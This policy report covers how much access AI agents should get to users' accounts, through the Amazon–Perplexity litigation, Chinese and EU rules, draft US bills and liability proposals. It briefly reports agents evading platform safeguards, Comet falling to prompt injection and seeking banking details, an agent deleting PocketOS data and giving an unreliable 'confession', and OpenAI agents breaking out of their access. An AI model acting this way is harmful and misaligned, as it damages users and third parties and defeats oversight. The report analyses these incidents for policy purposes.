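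The Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store and was pursuing the Perplexity case with an amended complaint. The complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August decision depended heavily on what those servers do, so a different account of the facts could produce a different result. The lawsuit has settled only that Amazon was not entitled to a temporary ban, given the facts the court had in August.

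As a side effect, the decision can encourage broad access when a platform issues no token. Wilson Sonsini advises agent providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use. A provider that holds a platform's token has the platform's consent and needn't avoid such connections. Without a token, the legally safer design is an assistant inside the user's signed-in browser, which can reach the whole account.

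### The Chinese order

Some commentators use "dual authorisation" for the idea that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Toh used the phrase in *AI Agent regulation*, a commentary on Chinese policy, to describe Judge Chesney's order, not a Chinese court's. That order no longer stands.

The closest Chinese decision is from the Guangzhou Internet Court, in an unfair competition case. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) reported in May that the court had ordered a developer to stop developing and operating an agent immediately. The agent had allegedly used operating-system controls to get around a platform's safeguards. Such an agent can have even broader access than Comet, because software with those controls may be able to read the screen and press buttons in any app on the device.

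Like Chesney's, the order is an interim measure, and it concerned the evasion of safeguards, so it doesn't establish that every agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. But it suggests that a Chinese platform can stop an agent by putting up a barrier and suing when the agent gets past it. For the agent's developer, that may have much the same effect as requiring both permissions.

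A Chinese industry standards committee had already issued guidelines in December 2025 against agents bypassing an app's verification by imitating a user, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The article added that a dual authorisation mechanism would still take time to establish.

### Security and self-interest

Platforms have real security reasons for objecting to agents in browsers. Kaba complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. He also cited press reports that Comet was open to prompt injection, and that it would follow a phishing email to a malicious site and ask the user for banking details. A disguised agent also makes fraud harder to detect, because a shop can't tell whether an unusual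 order came from the customer, the customer's agent or a thief.

Other complaints in the same letter have little to do with security. Kaba objected that Comet might not choose the best price, and that it didn't offer customers the chance to add a product to an existing delivery. These objections are about who should design the shopping experience, and a customer could reasonably accept a slower delivery in return for not having to visit the site.

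Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and has blocked dozens of outside agents. "AI agents don't have eyeballs", Perplexity told the court. Perplexity's own interest is just as obvious, since it would like people to start their shopping with Perplexity.

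Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, welcomed the result as a win for user control and for the journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study platforms. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the law should start by presuming that such agents are authorised. Goodman, in Tech Policy Press, quotes Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher's warning that shopping agents could become "a new form of corporate power", because whoever runs the agent decides which products and sellers people see. That danger exists whether Amazon or Perplexity runs the agent, but a platform that admits only its own agent leaves customers no other agent to switch to.

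In China, the messaging app WeChat blocked ByteDance's agent in December 2025, and by June 2026 its owner, Tencent, was testing its own agent inside the app (TMTPost's *Youzan Integrates with WeChat AI Ecosystem to Automate Merchant Operations* (2026)). This looks like Tencent protecting its market. But some banking apps blocked the same ByteDance agent, and banks have much less reason to keep out a rival assistant than Tencent does, and much more to lose from fraud.

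Most refusals probably involve both motives, and outsiders can't easily separate them. The access a platform offers in place of the full login is better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives. A credential limited to one $25 order would address most of Amazon's worries about stolen passwords and misled agents, but not about lost advertising. If a platform refuses both the browser and the credential, its security argument becomes much weaker.

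The argument about identification is harder for Perplexity to answer. A platform can't give an agent narrower powers than its user if it can't recognise the agent, so a disguised agent can't be given the access that would protect customers best. But Amazon had also acknowledged that the label it wanted would let it block the assistant. An agent provider has no commercial reason to identify itself to a company that will then block it, unless identification comes with some right of entry. European open banking law required apps to identify themselves and banks to let approved ones in.

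### How the AI AGENT Act would settle refusals

The June draft of Senator Mark Warner's bill, as described in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, proposes a similar trade for platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Once a provider had registered with the FTC, the platform would have to admit the provider's agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and couldn't change its interface or terms in a way that unreasonably undermined their access.

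The platform could block a provider that had not registered or had repeatedly committed fraud, and it could block an agent whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set reasonable limits on traffic and charge a provider that exceeded them, for instance by checking a product's price thousands of times an hour.

Security refusals would follow a separate procedure. The platform would file its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which would publish them. Each standard would have to be reasonably necessary to address a threat to users' data or to the platform. If the platform refused an agent under one of these standards, it would have to publish a report explaining why. The agent's provider would get 14 days to fix the fault and could appeal to the FTC. The 14 days are in square brackets in the summary, which usually means a figure is provisional.

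Under this procedure, Amazon could refuse Comet for being open to prompt injection, but it would have to state publicly what resistance it required. That standard would be awkward to write because, as David C warned, nobody may ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Requiring immunity would probably exclude every agent, including Amazon's own. A standard that capped the value of orders or barred new addresses would be much easier to meet in 14 days, and it would protect customers even when an injection succeeded. The bill contains no preference for such standards, but its procedure would make them easier to defend.

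The summary is unclear on whether a refused agent keeps its access during the 14 days. A dangerous agent stays connected for two weeks if it does, but otherwise a platform can disconnect a rival before arguing its case. The summary also includes no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a small provider locked out of the largest shop in the country might not survive a long wait.

The rule on equal treatment could make agents' access broader or narrower. It would require a platform with its own agent to offer outside agents "functionally equivalent access". If Amazon's agent could place any order, a $25 limit that applied only to Comet would probably break the rule. Amazon could comply by letting Comet place any order or by limiting its own agent as well. It would have a commercial reason to lift Comet's limit if it valued its own agent's convenience more than it feared the competition.

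### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has more experience with such duties. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) has imposed obligations on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, since March 2024. Gatekeepers that run operating systems or virtual assistants must let other companies' products work with the same features as their own products do. They may restrict this to protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. This test is somewhat stricter than the American bill's "reasonably necessary".

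The duty doesn't extend to online shops, so it wouldn't require Amazon to admit Comet. A separate duty lets users authorise another company to receive a continuous copy of their data from a gatekeeper. A European household could therefore use the DMA to let an agent read its Amazon orders, but not place them. This division between reading and acting is sensible, although the legislators were thinking about customers who wanted to switch services.

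Enforcement has been slow. In March 2025 the European Commission set out in detail how Apple had to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, and Apple challenged the decision in court. The next month the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for other breaches, Apple over its app store rules and Meta over consent to personalised advertising. Goodman says the interoperability duties are hard to enforce, citing Apple and Meta as examples, and expects difficulties for an American law modelled on them.

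When the question was directly about AI, the Commission used a different law, the EU's general competition rules, which allow emergency orders during an investigation. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, noted that in February 2026 the Commission was considering interim measures to reverse WhatsApp's exclusion of other companies' AI. The American bill has no obvious equivalent to these emergency orders for an agent waiting on an appeal.

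### Goodman's doubts

Goodman supports the bill's aims but doubts that the FTC can carry it out. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks some provisions, especially registration, require more independence than the FTC still has. The appeals procedure has the same weakness, because a commission under political pressure could accept a favoured platform's security reasons and reject the same reasons from another.

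Her other main doubt is about proof. The bill expects agents to keep records of what they do, but nobody can yet reliably record why they do it. If an agent buys the more expensive paper towels, it may have misjudged what the user wanted, or its provider may have built it to favour a seller. Goodman thinks the two will be difficult to tell apart. That would make it hard for a platform to show that a provider had repeatedly acted in bad faith, or for an honest provider to clear itself.

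A credential with a $25 spending limit avoids part of this problem, because Amazon could refuse a $40 order without finding out what the agent or its provider intended. Amazon still couldn't tell whether a $24 purchase was a good choice.

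## How could a binding rule be written and enforced?

A $25 spending limit is easy to enforce because the shop only has to compare two numbers. A law requiring such limits would be harder to write, since it would have to cover tasks nobody has listed yet. No legislature appears to have adopted a general rule that limits the access people give to their own agents. The sample rules below are therefore invented for illustration, but the household's electricity bill is a fair test of them.

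### A standard, fixed limits or a process

| Form of rule | Sample text | What it demands for the $120 bill | Would the full bank login be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | An agent may have no more access than its task needs. | permission to find the bill and pay it, ending afterwards | no for one bill, perhaps for "look after our money" |
| Fixed limits | An agent may not hold a password. Permission to pay must name the payee, cap the amount and expire within 24 hours. | a token much like Grant B | no |
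| Required process | Whoever sets up an agent must record why it has each permission and when that permission ends. | two short entries | yes, with 40 entries |

A general standard can stay in use as technology changes because it mentions no particular technology. However, a firm may find out that it has broken the standard only when a regulator or judge says so. A large company can pay lawyers to predict that decision, while a firm of five has to guess. In September 2026, some US senators were discussing such a standard for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That power would help with enforcement, but someone would still have to decide which steps are reasonable.

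Fixed limits are clear, and a bank can program them, but they can block legitimate payments and still allow large losses. A cap of $500 per payment would block the household's $1,400 rent, yet 60 payments of $500 would still empty its $30,000 savings account. To prevent that, the cap would have to apply to the total paid over a period. The sample's 24-hour expiry would also prohibit a standing permission to pay saved companies up to $150 a month, which is one of the better ways to spare users from constant approvals.

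Limits can also outlast the technology they were written for. A ban on sharing passwords may mean little once most people sign in with a fingerprint. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI models, for licensing independent verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". He is writing about catastrophic risk, but open banking had a similar problem. About two years after the European requirement to log in again every 90 days took effect, the UK dropped it. Legislators could write the required outcome into the statute, such as that a bank must be able to refuse a payee the customer hasn't approved. A regulator could then set the numerical limits and review them every two years.

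A required process would have helped at PocketOS, at least in principle, because anyone recording why the domain token needed each of its powers would have found no reason for it to delete volumes. But the record only helps if someone reads it, and an agent provider's own software could write 40 plausible reasons for the full bank login in seconds. In a commentary on safety plans for frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI argues that companies should ask what makes their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check". The same objection applies to a register of permissions. Households would click past it, so it seems most useful in organisations that employ someone to review it, and only for access beyond a standard bundle.

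### Who should have the duty

In *Liability Rules and Standards*, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked whether companies that are better able to identify and reduce risks should bear more responsibility. With agents, the party that can identify a risk is often not the one that can reduce it.

| Party | Can it see the task? | Can it restrict the credential? | Can it bear a $30,000 loss? |
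|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as the bank | no, only the requests | yes | usually |
| Agent provider | yes, including the user's instructions | only by asking for less or blocking actions in its own software | large ones can, start-ups may not |
| Deployer | yes, and it usually designed the job | yes, in its own systems | often, perhaps through insurance |
| User | yes, and only the user knows what they meant | only by choosing among the options on offer | rarely |

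It would make sense to require platforms such as banks to offer and enforce narrow credentials, and to require agent providers to request the narrowest one that does the job. If only the bank had a duty, the provider could still ask every customer for the broadest credential available, and a duty on the provider alone would fail whenever the bank had nothing narrower to issue. A deployer that connects an agent to its own systems would have both duties. Surapani and colleagues give deployers operational responsibility because they choose the tools, set the policies and supply the credentials, and the law already requires many of them to limit access.

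Several American proposals would also place duties on users. A 2025 product liability bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer to include anyone who operates an AI system for "personal or commercial use", which would cover households. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Such liability seems right for someone who turns an agent loose on other people's computers, but it would be harsh on a household whose bank offered no access narrower than a full login.

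Penalties for users would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because a bank often can't tell whether a person or an agent typed the password. Users who feared a fine might not report a theft. A ban on providers asking for passwords would be more practical, since a regulator can inspect a company's sign-up screen. That ban wouldn't reach software that people run at home, as Summer Yue ran OpenClaw. For such software, the law can do little except make narrow access the convenient option.

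The usual OAuth routine may not be convenient enough. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), submitted to NIST, SpruceID complains that requiring a new connection with a human present for every agent interaction "creates unnecessary overhead". Like Microsoft's security staff, SpruceID would give each agent a lasting identity and short-lived permissions, so that others could trace the agent's actions to a responsible person or organisation. SpruceID sells software for this, so it isn't neutral, but a lasting identity would let a household approve the arrangement once without giving the agent standing power to pay.

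Among small firms, the burden falls mainly on platforms. If building narrow credentials costs a bank $500,000, that is one cent per customer for a bank with 50 million customers and $25 for a bank with 20,000. A size exemption like the AI AGENT Act's threshold would remove the burden, but the rule would then not cover most banks or Railway. Because many small banks rent their online banking from a few suppliers, a longer deadline and a shared set of permission fields would probably reduce the cost more safely than an exemption.

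### Which actions should trigger the rule

A rule that covered every action would create too much paperwork for users, even for calendar entries. Each obvious way to limit the rule would still cover some harmless actions and miss some serious ones.

| Trigger | Harmless case it catches | Serious case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sector: finance and health care | looking up a clinic's opening hours | deleting PocketOS's bookings |
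| Type of action: payment, deletion, disclosure, filing or message | deleting a duplicate photo | changing the address on a bank account, so that a thief receives the new card |
| Amount: over $500 | paying the usual landlord $1,400 | sending one medical record to an employer |
| Reversibility: the platform can't undo it | a 50-cent parking payment | a deletion with a 48-hour undo that nobody notices for a week |

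Harm thresholds usually come from debates about disasters and are far too high for delegated access. A confidential Anthropic proposal obtained by Politico would have the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An agent that emptied the savings of 10,000 households with $30,000 each would cause $300 million in damage, less than a third of the damage threshold.

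A trigger could also depend on how the agent behaves. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which she has since revised, includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. That covers an agent that steals the household's $30,000 in savings, but probably not one that loses the same amount by mistakenly sending it to the wrong account, because theft normally requires intent.

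Platforms can change how reversible an action is, which they can't do with the other triggers. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adjust obligations according to whether a harm can be contained and remedied. If deletions that customers could undo for 48 hours faced lighter rules, a company like Railway would have a reason to add the delay before an accident instead of after one. Whether the rule covers a case would still have to depend on the type of action, because a regulator can list payments and deletions in advance but can't easily predict which of them somebody will notice in time.

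A workable rule might therefore read roughly as follows.

- A platform that lets software pay, delete, disclose, file or send on a customer's behalf must offer credentials limited by recipient or object, by total and by time. It must refuse any request outside those limits.
- An agent provider must request the narrowest credential on offer that does the job, and may not ask for a password.
- Adding payees, changing contact details and deleting permanently each require a separate choice by the customer.
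- Lighter terms apply where the customer can undo the action for at least 48 hours and receives a notice of it.

Under this rule, the customer could no longer grant broad access by accident but could still grant it deliberately, much as someone signing a power of attorney can initial every line.

### Proving that access was necessary

The requirement to ask for the narrowest credential "that does the job" is the hardest part to verify, because competent engineers can disagree about which permissions a job needs. Suppose two engineers each list the permissions an agent needs to find and pay this month's electricity bill. The first lists reading messages from the electricity company and paying that company. The second lists those two and four more: checking the account balance to avoid an overdraft, checking recent payments to avoid paying twice, searching the whole inbox in case the company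 has changed its email address, and sending the user a receipt.

They disagree about which failures an agent should be able to handle, and neither has made a mistake. A regulator can't settle that disagreement by looking at the code. Experiments like PRISM's can measure how much a permission helps, but if reading the balance raises the success rate from 98% to 99%, someone must still decide whether one point makes that permission "necessary". The answer may change with the next model, which might find the bill without searching the inbox.

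Regulators could avoid much of this by checking only for clear excess, meaning access no competent engineer would defend for the task. Both engineers would reject the power to change the account's address, and both would have refused to let PocketOS's domain token delete volumes. This test would miss some unnecessary access but catch the kind that has caused much of the damage so far.

Other parts of the rule are easier to test. An inspector can take a token that permits $120 to the electricity company and send the bank requests that it should refuse, such as a payment of $121, a payment to another account, or one made a minute after the token expires. The inspector only has to see whether the bank refuses them, not judge what the task needed. Some policy languages also let software check every request that a policy could allow. This check can prove that no permitted request pays a stranger,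 but not that the agent needed to read the inbox. SpruceID recommends these languages because, as it acknowledges, least privilege is hard to establish for agents whose methods are unpredictable.

Tests for excess permissions need more care. Comparing what an agent could do with what it did will find a lot of unused access, but some of it may be there for emergencies. An agent that monitors a server might have permission to restart it but not need to for a year. Treating that permission as a violation would encourage firms to have their agents use every permission now and then.

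Logs should show who granted the access, for which task, what the agent requested and whether the platform allowed it. Refused requests belong in the log too, since a sudden run of them may be the first sign of prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably do all three from start to finish. SpruceID suggests logs that nobody can alter without detection, and requests for extra access that a reviewer can understand without having followed the task. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because a full record of what a household's agent did would be another copy of the household's private mail.

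Recording why an agent acted is harder. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works (Roll Call). These records would give investigators useful leads, but a model's stated reasons can be as unreliable as the PocketOS agent's "confession", so proof that a platform enforced its limits shouldn't depend on them.

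Certification could spare small firms from arguing each of these points with a regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a certificate from a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption under the AI AGENT Act that the provider complied, so anyone who disagreed would have to prove that it had not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues for the opposite approach in federal rules on frontier AI, saying that compliance should not create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

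The group's position seems safer for agents, because a certificate can give false assurance. If a body tested an agent in March and the provider replaced its model in April, the bank's refusals would still work, but no one would know which permissions the new model requests. A certificate should therefore state which version and tests it covers, and count as evidence without deciding the case.

If providers choose and pay their own certifiers, the lenient ones will attract the most business. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that government assessment could be faster and more independent for roughly five frontier labs, but a government could hardly inspect every company that offers an agent. It could instead check random samples of the access grants each provider issues. An auditor who draws 300 of a provider's grants at random and finds none clearly excessive can be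 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its grants are. Checking 300 grants is manageable, but the method works only if the auditor, rather than the provider, chooses the sample.

### Making somebody pay instead

Legislators could also let companies grant whatever access they like but make them strictly liable for the damage. A victim wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless, so a court wouldn't need to decide which of the two engineers was right. The Institute for Law & AI responds to the worry that this would hurt innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause.

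Liability leads a company to narrow access when

yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss × share the company expects to pay > yearly cost of narrowing

As an invented example, suppose each household that gives an agent its full bank login has a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing $30,000, and narrow access would remove nearly all of that risk for $10 a year. The expected loss is $30 a year per household, so the company will narrow access even without a rule requiring it if it expects to pay more than a third of the losses. The law can change the share of losses that the company pays.

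Several things reduce that share. Terms of service may make users give up the right to sue. A user who has lost $120 won't hire a lawyer, and a user whose medical records have leaked may never find out which agent leaked them. A start-up with $2 million can't pay for a $30 million loss, whatever a court orders, so it may rationally behave as if it owed only a fifteenth of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help with that problem, because an insurer could demand narrow credentials before covering the company.

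Some of the proposals deal with the other gaps. A model strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would ban liability waivers and forced arbitration, allow class actions, and cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's losses onto somebody else. But that bill covers only catastrophic harms, so it wouldn't help the household. The institute's separate product liability bill would allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any responsible company in the chain. A bank that might have to pay for an agent provider's mistake would have a strong reason to insist on narrow credentials, but an equally strong reason to refuse agents altogether.

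It also matters which company is liable. Anthropic made the model that deleted PocketOS's data, but it did not create the token, store it in a file or run the service that accepted it. Making the model's developer pay might produce a more careful model, but it would do less to narrow the token's permissions than making the platform or the agent provider pay.

### The SAFE AI Act, the Senate hearing and the California suit

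The liability proposals closest to becoming federal law mostly concern developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed on 2 December (Targeted News Service). They have not yet introduced the bill. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

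The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the draft the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills but criticise the 18-month wait before most of its measures would start. The liability provision fits cases like the Hugging Face break-in, or an agent forwarding a friend's private message to a stranger. It probably wouldn't cover the household's stolen savings, because the household is the agent's user, not a third party.

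At the Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Hawley, who chaired it, argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible. His bill, announced the day before, would impose liability for reckless design and deployment and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He warned that criminal laws may be hard to use where they require proof of intent, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

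A recklessness test would give providers less reason to limit agents' access than strict liability would. If most providers ask for the whole mailbox, a provider that does the same can say it followed normal practice. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China, so even this milder rule may struggle to win support. The White House had meanwhile announced a safety commitment signed by AI executives. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Roll Call), which presumably means no court could enforce it.

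California is testing what existing law can do. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports the allegation that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight. Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents and argued that responsibility lies with the companies that build and run AI models, not with the software. The state also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. The case is less than a month old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

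The suit is an imperfect test of least privilege because OpenAI's agents broke out of the access they had been given. A victory for California would establish more about containing agents than about how much access to grant them. It could still affect providers of ordinary agents. A provider that advertised "we see only what we need" while reading the whole mailbox could face a deception claim, and a provider that had read six governments' warnings about broad access would struggle to argue that a resulting loss was unforeseeable.

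Other proposals would either expand or limit AI developers' liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from liability if they disclose how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to try again.

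Rules about access are still needed. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed one frontier developer's plan for regulation and concluded that the plan's other obligations would get their consequences from liability for severe harms, but that the developer had not turned liability into a usable standard. The AI AGENT Act also leaves open who pays. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A judge would have to work out what "good" meant. If the agent's credential had included a $300 limit, the booking site would have refused the booking or would have to explain why it didn't.

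Fixed limits could give courts that standard even where no regulator enforces them. If the household's savings disappeared, its lawyer could ask why the agent provider had taken the full login when the bank offered a token limited to $120. The provider could easily defend itself if the bank offered no such token, so the platform would first have to be required to issue one.
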